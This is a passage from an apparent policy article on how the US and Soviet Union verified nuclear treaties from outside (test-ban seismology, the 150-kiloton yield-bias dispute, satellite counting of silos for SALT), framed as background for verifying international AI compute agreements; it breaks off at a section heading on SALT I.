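# Unilateral verification in Cold War nuclear arms control and its limits for agreements on AI

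## What verification by national means is, and which treaties relied on it

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit, ban or give up certain weapons. Verification means judging whether the other side is keeping that promise. Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several agreements on nuclear weapons and checked compliance almost entirely from outside, with satellites, radars, seismometers and radio receivers. Neither government let the other's inspectors into its nuclear bases. Their treaties called these tools "national technical means of verification", and what the tools could detect largely determined what the two governments were willing to limit.

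Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes monitoring as gathering data and verification as the judgment that political leaders eventually make about the data. For example, analysts may count the silos in a satellite photograph of a missile field, but officials still have to decide whether the count breaks the treaty. If the treaty is vague or the pictures are poor, two honest officials can disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, puts treaty language first among the parts of a verification system because the text defines what analysts should look for.

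In the US-Soviet treaties, each government judged for itself whether the other was complying. No independent body collected data or ruled on disputes (Podvig and Woolf 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). The two sides discussed complaints in a standing commission, and a government that remained unsatisfied could leave the treaty as a last resort.

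*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides verification into two kinds according to whether the state being checked takes part. Unilateral verification needs no help from that state. It covers technical collection, spies, intrusion into computer networks, and open sources such as newspapers. In cooperative verification, the state may make a declaration (a formal statement of what it has and where), accept on-site inspections, or allow monitoring devices at its facilities. Some agreements also provide for challenge inspections, in which the verifying side names a site to visit because it suspects a violation there.

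National technical means, or national means for short, are the technical part of unilateral verification. Satellites photograph silos, shipyards and airfields. Radars track missiles in flight, and seismometers register underground explosions. Radio receivers pick up telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, which engineers can use to work out its performance. All of these systems operate from outside the other country's territory. Inspections exist only where a treaty creates them, but both governments would have used national means without one, as the Congressional Research Service notes, because these systems supply basic intelligence about an adversary.

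The two kinds overlap somewhat. From 1972 the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's national means or hide weapons from them, which was itself a form of help. But these agreements didn't require either country to admit foreign officials, and writers on arms control normally count them as verified by national means.

### What verification is for

The Congressional Research Service and Harack and colleagues identify the same three purposes for verification. It should detect violations early enough for the other side to respond, deter cheating, and build confidence over time by letting states show that they are complying. Verification deters partly because a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. It also makes cheating harder, because a violator has to build secret facilities or disguise existing ones, which can make it less confident that the hidden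 weapons would be militarily useful.

No verification system can detect every violation. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. A violation was militarily significant if it could undermine US security, which a single spare missile in storage could not. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also covered militarily insignificant violations, on the ground that ignoring them would be politically damaging. The Congressional Research Service judges that the two standards were much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

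How much certainty a government wants from verification depends on how much a violation could harm it. According to Harack and colleagues, states held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades until they had worked out how to verify compliance. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

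In verification, it is far easier to prove that something exists than that it does not. A state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by exploding one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Even if it opens every site it has declared, the other side may still suspect that there are undeclared ones. Numerical limits have the same problem, because complying with a limit of 1,000 launchers means having no 1,001st anywhere in the country, and visiting the first thousand cannot prove that.

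Harack and colleagues describe some partial remedies. States tie their checks to declarations, which are definite statements that can turn out to be false, and search separately for anything the declarations leave out. Where a forbidden activity depends on an input in limited supply, states account for as much of that input as they can, which limits what anyone could do with the rest. National means are most useful in the search for omissions, because a satellite passes over declared and undeclared places alike. However, national means work well in that search only for objects that are big, slow to build and hard to mistake for something else.

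### The trade-off between transparency and security

A government could settle most doubts about its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but governments rarely offer this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the refusal to a trade-off. Access that proves compliance also reveals other things an opponent could use in a war or an arms race, such as how to attack a base, how good the other weapons on it are, or how depleted its stockpiles are. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access shows the inspecting side enough to verify compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected side.

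They set this out in a bargaining model. One state can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The other state detects an attempt with probability *τ*. An agreement spares both sides the cost of conflict or an arms race, a saving worth *S* in total, and *δ* discounts the future. Write *G* for how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under the punishment that follows if its cheating comes to light. Then an agreement without any inspections can hold only if

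*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left-hand expression is the largest reward that the other side can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheat will lose it. A cheat loses the reward if the other side detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, since the new weapons then become known. The right-hand expression is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose *δ* is close to 1, *λ* and *k* are both 0.1, *S* is 1 and *G* is 5. The chance of detection then has to be at least one in three. If *G* doubles to 10, the chance has to be nearly nine in ten. Monitoring therefore has to be better for weapons that would change the balance of power more.

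If satellites and spies reach the required level by themselves, the two states can make a deal without access, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, which raises *τ*. In the model, though, openness also increases what the other side could gain by attacking or by building more weapons of its own, and beyond some point the other side would rather do that than keep the agreement. An open deal is possible only if the necessary openness is below that point.

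How much an inspection would expose depends largely on which secrets lie near the limited item. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making weapons from it. Inspectors could check the production ban at a small number of large plants. To check the ban on making weapons, they might need to enter many military bases, because a small team can do the work quickly and pass it off as a test of conventional explosives.

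Verification by national means predates nuclear weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties, signed between the world wars, limited the great powers' large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. States could quickly put conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to military use, so only inspectors could have checked such limits, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Similarly, a 1951 CIA report said that thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. Most later superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

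The theory fits these cases, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and measure the severity of the trade-off by what officials believed at the time, and such beliefs change with politics. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts think relations between Washington and Moscow improved before the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which makes those treaties a result of the thaw. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attributed to the politics of the negotiations. The scores are rough because their weights are a matter of choice. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger place as well. According to the New Books Network summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement*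 (2026) links both the making of agreements and the intrusiveness of their verification to uncertainty about domestic political change. The trade-off explains why a state turns inspectors away better than it predicts when the state will change its mind.

### How far the claim about 1987 holds

Harack and colleagues write that states verified all agreements on nuclear weapon controls unilaterally until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Their source is *Looking Back*, a 2007 article in *Arms Control Today* by Rose Gottemoeller, a former US official responsible for nonproliferation. In the main text, she makes the narrower claim that the INF Treaty was the first "in U.S. treaty history" to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil. In an endnote, she adds that arms control treaties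 had previously depended on national technical means. She does not specify which treaties, but the article is about American and Soviet missiles, so she probably means agreements between those two countries.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 contained no inspections. Neither did the two 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), one on missile defences and one on long-range missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as relying on national means alone. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, added a shared list of weapon numbers but did not provide for inspectors.

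Two agreements provided for on-site observation or inspection before the INF Treaty did. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, eleven years earlier than the INF Treaty, gave each superpower the right to send observers to certain large groups of explosions on the other's territory, but it did not enter into force until 1990. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 on military activities in Europe included on-site inspections and overflights, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it dealt with troop movements and exercises and was politically, not legally, binding.

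The claim is not true of all nuclear agreements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans nuclear explosions and military bases on the continent, and Article VII (United Nations Treaty Series) gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to all of it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, requires its members to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and provides for special inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. According to Mayhew and colleagues, these safeguards use inspectors and samples to check each state's declarations, and seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

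These exceptions roughly fit the trade-off. Antarctica held no military secrets, and the Congressional Research Service observes that inspections there could reveal nothing about anyone's forces unless somebody had broken the treaty. IAEA inspectors went mainly to civilian plants in countries without nuclear weapons. An accurate version of the claim is that, before the INF Treaty, no agreement in force that limited American and Soviet nuclear arms or tests let either side's inspectors onto the other's territory.

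The main nuclear agreements of the period, by year of signature, were these:

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Observers with free access |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National means |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies | National means for orbit; visits to stations on the Moon and other bodies |
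| Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) | Nuclear weapons in Latin America | IAEA safeguards and special inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside a coastal zone | Observation by each party; inspection by agreement if doubts remained |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defence sites and interceptors | National means |
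| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | National means |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974, in force 1990) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT) | National means, with an exchange of test-site data |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976, in force 1990) | Underground explosions for civil purposes | National means, exchanged data, and observers at large group explosions |
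| SALT II (1979, never in force) | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | National means, with a shared list of weapon numbers |
| Treaty of Rarotonga (1985) | Nuclear weapons in the South Pacific | IAEA safeguards and special inspections |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National means, data exchange and on-site inspections |

### Terms used in proposals on AI

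Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence use several technical terms. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. For large models, both take place mostly on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. "Compute" means this hardware, or the amount of calculation it performs. Harack and colleagues consider compute easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an agreement forbids or regulates an activity. The common unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which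 performs up to about 10^15 operations per second at a numerical precision common in training and draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would take about a month to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and would draw roughly 10 megawatts. In distributed training, several data centers work on the same model. An undeclared site is a facility that an agreement covers but its owner has not reported.

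## Nuclear test bans, 1958 to 1976: limits set where detection was possible

The first limits the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on their nuclear weapons programmes were on test explosions. Fallout had made testing unpopular. In early 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers had expected, and its fallout gave twenty-three men on a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon called for a halt to testing, the first such proposal according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

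In October 1958, American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Geneva to discuss a ban on all tests. They had to consider which tests a government could detect from outside the testing country, which depended mainly on where the explosion took place.

### Detecting a test from abroad

An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles, which the wind carries across borders. The United States discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949, when a sampler on a B-29 flying between Alaska and Japan picked up debris. Air sampling can also detect an underground test that leaks, but a deeply buried explosion may release nothing to collect.

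An underwater explosion can be detected from far away because its sound travels across whole oceans. In March 1968, four American listening stations in the Pacific recorded what turned out to be the loss of a Soviet submarine, which was far quieter than a nuclear explosion in the sea. Analysts estimated the position of the wreck from the differences in the sound's arrival time at the stations.

The United States built the Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests in space. No air absorbs an explosion's X-rays there, so a distant satellite can register them. Each of the first Velas carried 12 X-ray detectors and 18 detectors for neutrons and gamma rays. Later models also carried light sensors called bhangmeters to detect explosions in the atmosphere by their double flash. A nuclear fireball in air gives off an intense flash lasting about a millisecond, dims while the shock wave hides it, and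 then brightens again for longer. Very few other events produce that pattern.

Seismometers can record the waves from an underground nuclear test thousands of kilometres away. In July 1985 an array in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the background noise. But earthquakes shake the ground too, so analysts have to identify an event as well as detect it. The study's *Executive Summary* says analysts could classify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes from location and depth alone, because the events were too deep or in places where nobody could plausibly have fired a bomb. For the rest, they compared types of wave. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which mainly creates compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, which creates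 strong shear waves. The difference is harder to see in weak signals, and blasts in mines and quarries look much like small nuclear tests.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. A government could also try to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The pressure spreads over the cavity walls and may be too weak to crack the rock, so much less energy escapes as seismic waves. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome, where they exploded a 5.3-kiloton device in 1964 and a 0.38-kiloton device in the resulting cavity in 1966.

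The Executive Summary estimates that full decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, could make its seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, calculated that a fully muffled 10-kiloton test in Soviet salt would register at magnitude 3.4. By his formula, an ordinary buried explosion of roughly 50 tons would produce the same reading. But the cavity would have to be enormous, and the Office of Technology Assessment did not consider decoupling a credible way to hide tests above 10 kilotons.

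When the seismic record was ambiguous, the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of the tremor. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept; neither came from a seismologist, as an article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on strategy, points out. Inspections that reduced the doubt also created opportunities for spying, an early form of the trade-off between transparency and security. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a ban.

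The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For each of these environments there was a way to detect a test from abroad. The treaty prohibits an underground explosion only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, where other governments can sample the air. However, the United States agreed to the ban on tests in space before its monitoring satellites were in orbit. The first Vela satellites were launched on 17 October, a week after the treaty took effect.

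The treaty removed a major source of fallout, but the number of tests did not decline after 1963, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's count, because the superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new warheads. A ban on underground tests would have restricted weapons development more, but it was also the ban that most needed inspectors.

### The 150-kiloton threshold

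Eleven years later the two governments still disagreed about inspections. A White House paper of May 1976, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, refers to a "longstanding impasse" and explains that in the spring of 1974 the two countries agreed to look for another partial limit. They chose to ban only large underground tests, which seismometers worldwide could detect and identify. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, set the maximum at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

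Drafting the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took about three weeks, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a recollection from the Soviet side. The negotiators had the text printed on treaty paper with a blank space for the yield limit. The limit had more to do with weapons programmes than with seismology, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets replied, Washington sent word overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150.

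American seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits from outside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine think officials most likely chose 150 kilotons because it interfered least with American weapons work. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, for its biggest tests. National means could not verify some very low limits, which ruled those out, but this does not explain why the chosen limit was so high.

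The limit took effect only in April 1976, and for the 20 months before that both countries could test the large warheads they wanted. According to Sykes, the Soviet Union set off a number of explosions of 500 kilotons or more at Novaya Zemlya during that time. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had used the interval to collect enough data to certify its next generation of warheads.

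The treaty also needed a companion agreement on nuclear explosions used for engineering. Without one, either country could have tested a large weapon and claimed that the explosion was for construction. The Soviet Union wanted to go on using nuclear explosions for engineering, as Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, told reporters at a White House briefing in 1976. Over the years it used more than a hundred, for purposes such as digging canals and making underground storage for oil and gas.

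The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 took 18 months to negotiate. It applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion and allowed groups of simultaneous explosions to total 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismometers record such a group as one large event, so it is hard to tell whether any single charge exceeded the limit. The explosions could also take place far from the known test sites, in rock that foreign seismologists had not studied. The treaty therefore provided for observers at large group explosions. By the time the treaty entered into force, however, the United States had not carried out a peaceful explosion for 17 years and the Soviet programme had effectively ended.

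### How geology could make a legal test look illegal

To enforce a threshold, analysts have to measure explosions as well as detect them. They start with the magnitude, *m*<sub>b</sub>, which they calculate from the first compression waves to arrive:

*m*<sub>b</sub> = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the recorded ground motion in nanometres, *T* is the time in seconds that one wave takes to pass, and *C* corrects for distance. Analysts average the results from many stations and convert the average into an explosive yield, *Y*, in kilotons. Sykes derived this formula for Shagan River in Kazakhstan, the main site for large Soviet tests after 1976:

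*m*<sub>b</sub> = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ *Y*

In the 1970s American analysts had no such formula. They knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and of some French tests in the Sahara, but they had almost no confirmed yields from Soviet sites. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in compression waves, while the older, colder rock under Kazakhstan absorbs little. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher than an equal one set off in similar rock in Nevada. Seismologists could estimate this difference, which they call the bias, by comparing compression waves with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock.

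Suppose the Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons at Shagan River. By Sykes's formula the magnitude is 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or about 6.20. Sykes used a bias of 0.35, so the corresponding formula for hard rock in Nevada begins with 4.13 instead of 4.48. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula gets

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.20 − 4.13) / 0.79 ≈ 2.62

which is a yield of about 420 kilotons. The legal test appears nearly three times too large, because an error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield. With a bias of 0.3 the multiple is 2.4, and with 0.4 it is 3.2. A partial correction leaves part of the error in place:

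| Correction applied, in magnitude units | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test | Smallest test that appears to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 420 kilotons | about 54 kilotons |
| 0.175, half the bias | about 250 kilotons | about 90 kilotons |
| 0.35, the full bias | 150 kilotons | just over 150 kilotons |

These figures illustrate the size of the problem but do not reproduce the government's estimates, because the constants in the official American formula were classified.

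American officials had already seen the error in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on Amchitka Island in Alaska, where the rock transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

Stating the limit as a magnitude would have avoided converting magnitude to yield. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) suggested a threshold of magnitude 5.8 and said that any limit should apply equally to both countries. But by Sykes's formula, magnitude 5.8 corresponds to about 130 kilotons in hard rock in Nevada and about 47 kilotons at Shagan River.

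### The charges of cheating

The negotiators of 1974 had anticipated the problem. Their protocol restricted tests to named sites and required each side to hand over geological data, along with the yields of two past explosions for each distinct testing area. With those yields, seismologists could have calibrated their formulas to the Soviet rock. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which successive American administrations did not complete. President Carter sought a complete test ban instead, and the Reagan administration wanted stronger verification first. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988.

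In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As the table shows, that choice could make a legal test near the limit look like a large violation. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction for the repeated American accusations, from 1981 to 1990, of "likely" Soviet violations, though the US government raised the correction several times during those years as evidence accumulated.

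Seismic yield estimates were usually considered accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses also told Congress that, because of this random error, a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. This was possible, but a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of this happening in two such tests was about 1 in 1,600. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance whether the error would make a test look smaller or larger, and both were equally likely.

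Averaging more tests does not remove a bias. If analysts had overcorrected for the Kazakh rock, the Soviet Union could have exceeded the limit repeatedly without appearing to. The Air Force panel therefore had reason to be cautious, but its caution made false accusations more likely.

The charges had some support beyond the size of individual readings. The largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty took effect, and some officials inferred that the Soviets had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that the Soviet Union may instead have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya. It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method gave estimates above the limit for about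 as many American tests. Measurement error would produce this result if both countries were testing up to 150 kilotons but no higher.

Seismologists could also reduce random error by combining estimates from different types of wave. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, their average is accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Sykes and his colleagues used compression waves and, where available, surface waves to estimate an average yield of 149.7 kilotons for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986.

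Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured further limits on testing. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River* (Ringdal and Marshall, 1989) is a useful check because it calibrated its estimates differently, using a 1965 explosion that the Soviet Union had set off to dig a reservoir. According to Soviet publications, the crater had a radius of 204 metres, and crater radius in metres followed the rule 51 × *Y*<sup>1/3.4</sup>, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. This gives a yield of 111 kilotons. Sykes reports that his own estimates for the site agree with Ringdal and Marshall's to within about 15 percent. Ringdal and Marshall also found that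 compression-wave magnitudes differed by about 0.15 between the two ends of Shagan River. By Sykes's formula, that difference is enough to change an estimated yield by half, so even a calibration at one point of the site might not have been right for all of it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet tests at the test site. Its preferred instrument, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. However, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes a result near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also requires the testing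 state to let foreign technicians prepare the site, so it cannot detect secret tests.

In 1988 each country let the other measure one explosion at its test site, with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans called unreliable, had measured 140. American officials insisted that the explosion had been legal, and the CORRTEX readings were within its stated margin of error for a legal test. But the officials had to allow for measurement error, which they had not always done when judging Soviet tests.

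At Shagan River on 14 September, the on-site teams measured 115 and 122 kilotons, according to the *New York Times*. Sykes and a colleague found that these figures agreed with their seismic formula, which already included the full bias correction. This was the strongest single piece of evidence that geology had made the earlier Soviet tests look larger than they were, but it came from only one explosion, and both governments kept the official measurements classified.

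In 1989 Soviet scientists published yields for a number of older tests. They reported 165 and 140 kilotons for two 1972 explosions at Shagan River, close to Sykes's seismic estimates of 154 and 138. His formula changed very little when he left out the Soviet figures. He concluded that every test at the site from 1976 to mid-1988 was consistent with compliance. Five had best estimates above the limit, between 157 and 170 kilotons, and he acknowledged that seismology could not rule out violations of 10 percent or less. Such small excesses would have mattered little militarily, and the two governments had agreed in the 1970s to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

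The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismometers would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once seismologists had calibrated them with a few explosions of known yield, so the experiment did not show that reliable measurement always required foreigners at the test site. The Soviet government was by then willing to accept foreign seismometers on its territory. In 1986 it had let the Natural Resources Defense Council set up three stations around the Kazakh test site, but in 1987 the White House turned down a proposal from members of Congress for twelve official stations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration was prolonging the dispute to avoid a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, gave their view some support when he wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the limitations of CORRTEX for this reason.

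The two governments settled the matter in June 1990 by replacing the original protocols with new ones that allowed both methods. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new protocols provided for seismic and on-site yield measurements of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and for inspections above 35 kilotons. The threshold and peaceful explosions treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, sixteen and fourteen years after they were signed.

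## SALT I and SALT II, 1969 to 1979: counting missiles from outside

In November 1969 American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on the missiles and bombers that each country could use against the other's territory. The United States had insisted on some form of on-site inspection since 1946, and the Soviet Union had usually refused, arguing that inspection was an excuse for spying. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) traces how the United States dropped the demand. By 1965 some American officials believed they could verify limits on missile launchers without visiting them. In 1967 an assistant secretary of defense publicly suggested relying on "our own unilateral capability", and from July 1968 the government was privately willing to do so. Officially it kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union refused to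 consider them further.

Soviet attitudes to satellites had changed too. In 1960 a Soviet writer on international law wrote that gathering intelligence from orbit was unlawful. Three years later, according to Perry, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a test ban. By then the Soviet Union had begun launching its own photographic satellites.

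### What the satellites could see

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned film from orbit in August 1960. Corona and the two systems that followed it, Gambit and Hexagon, dropped their film in capsules that came down by parachute until an aircraft caught them in mid-air. The resolutions below come from *History in Photos* (2024), published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites. Resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still look separate.

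| Satellite | Years in use | Resolution | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1960–1972 | 6 to 12 metres at first, later 2 to 3 metres | Searching large areas |
| Gambit-1 | 1963–1967 | 0.6 to 0.9 metres | Close views of chosen sites |
| Gambit-3 | 1966–1984 | Better than 0.3 metres | Close views of chosen sites |
| Hexagon | 1971–1984 | 0.6 to 2 metres | Searching large areas |

Hexagon could photograph a strip up to 685 kilometres across in one sweep. McDonald and Widlake (2012), in *Looking Closer and Looking Broader*, report that its planners wanted each mission to cover about 20 million square nautical miles, roughly three times the area of the Soviet Union, and that a few missions covered far more. Despite cloud cover, Hexagon got clear pictures of about 80 percent of its main target area in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Its missions lasted nearly 130 days on average.

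Analysts could not see the photographs until a film capsule came down, which made these satellites poor at following a crisis. The delay mattered much less for arms control, because building a missile base took longer than filling a capsule.

McDonald and Widlake worked for the agency that built the satellites, and they praise them freely. But they also note that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA during the first SALT negotiations, reportedly worried that the Soviet Union might stage "Potemkin Village" tricks for the cameras. The term comes from the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

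### How analysts counted silos and submarines

The largest part of the Soviet force consisted of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, concrete shafts that each hold one missile upright under a heavy door. Analysts began with the wide-area pictures and compared each new set with older ones of the same region, looking for new roads, fences and excavations. Hexagon's orbit took it over a given place with the sun at the same angle each time, so the shadows in two pictures matched unless something on the ground had changed. Analysts could also use shadows to calculate heights. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, an object that casts a 10-metre shadow is 10 × tan 30°, or about 5.8 metres tall.

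When the search turned up a possible missile site, controllers pointed a Gambit camera at it. Interpreters could enlarge the negatives up to a hundred times to measure the silo and judge which missile it was for. They followed the site through later missions until the silo was complete, then added it to the total. When the Soviet Union took an old silo out of service, they tracked that work the same way and subtracted the silo from the total.

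Analysts could count submarine missile launchers without finding the submarines at sea. A missile submarine took years to build, and once its hull was in the water, a satellite could photograph the hatches over its launch tubes. Analysts added up the tubes on all the submarines that had left the yards to get the number of launchers. Deciding when to start counting a new submarine was harder. Under rules the two governments adopted in 1974, its launchers counted from the day it left port for sea trials. If they took the Soviet total above 740, the Soviet Union had to finish dismantling the same number of older launchers within four months.

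The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified transcript of a secret hearing, gives an idea of how accurate the count was. In 1975 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would report six submarine launchers above 740, and noted that one more submarine might already have started trials. The Soviets reported 23 above 740. American analysts checked and found the Soviet figure correct, so their estimate had been 17 launchers too low, about 2 percent of the total. Exceeding 740 was legal because the Soviet Union had already begun to dismantle 34 older launchers.

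Silos and missile submarines were large and slow to build, like the battleships of the interwar naval treaties. Silos also could not be moved and had no civilian use. If analysts overlooked a silo on one mission, they had many more chances to find it before it held a working missile. But photographs did not always show what a silo was for. In 1973, American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet missile bases. If the silos were meant for missiles, they would have been a violation. Soviet officials said they were protected control posts for launch crews. The United States gradually accepted this explanation as more intelligence arrived, but did not close the matter until early 1977.

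### Why SALT I limited launchers and left warheads alone

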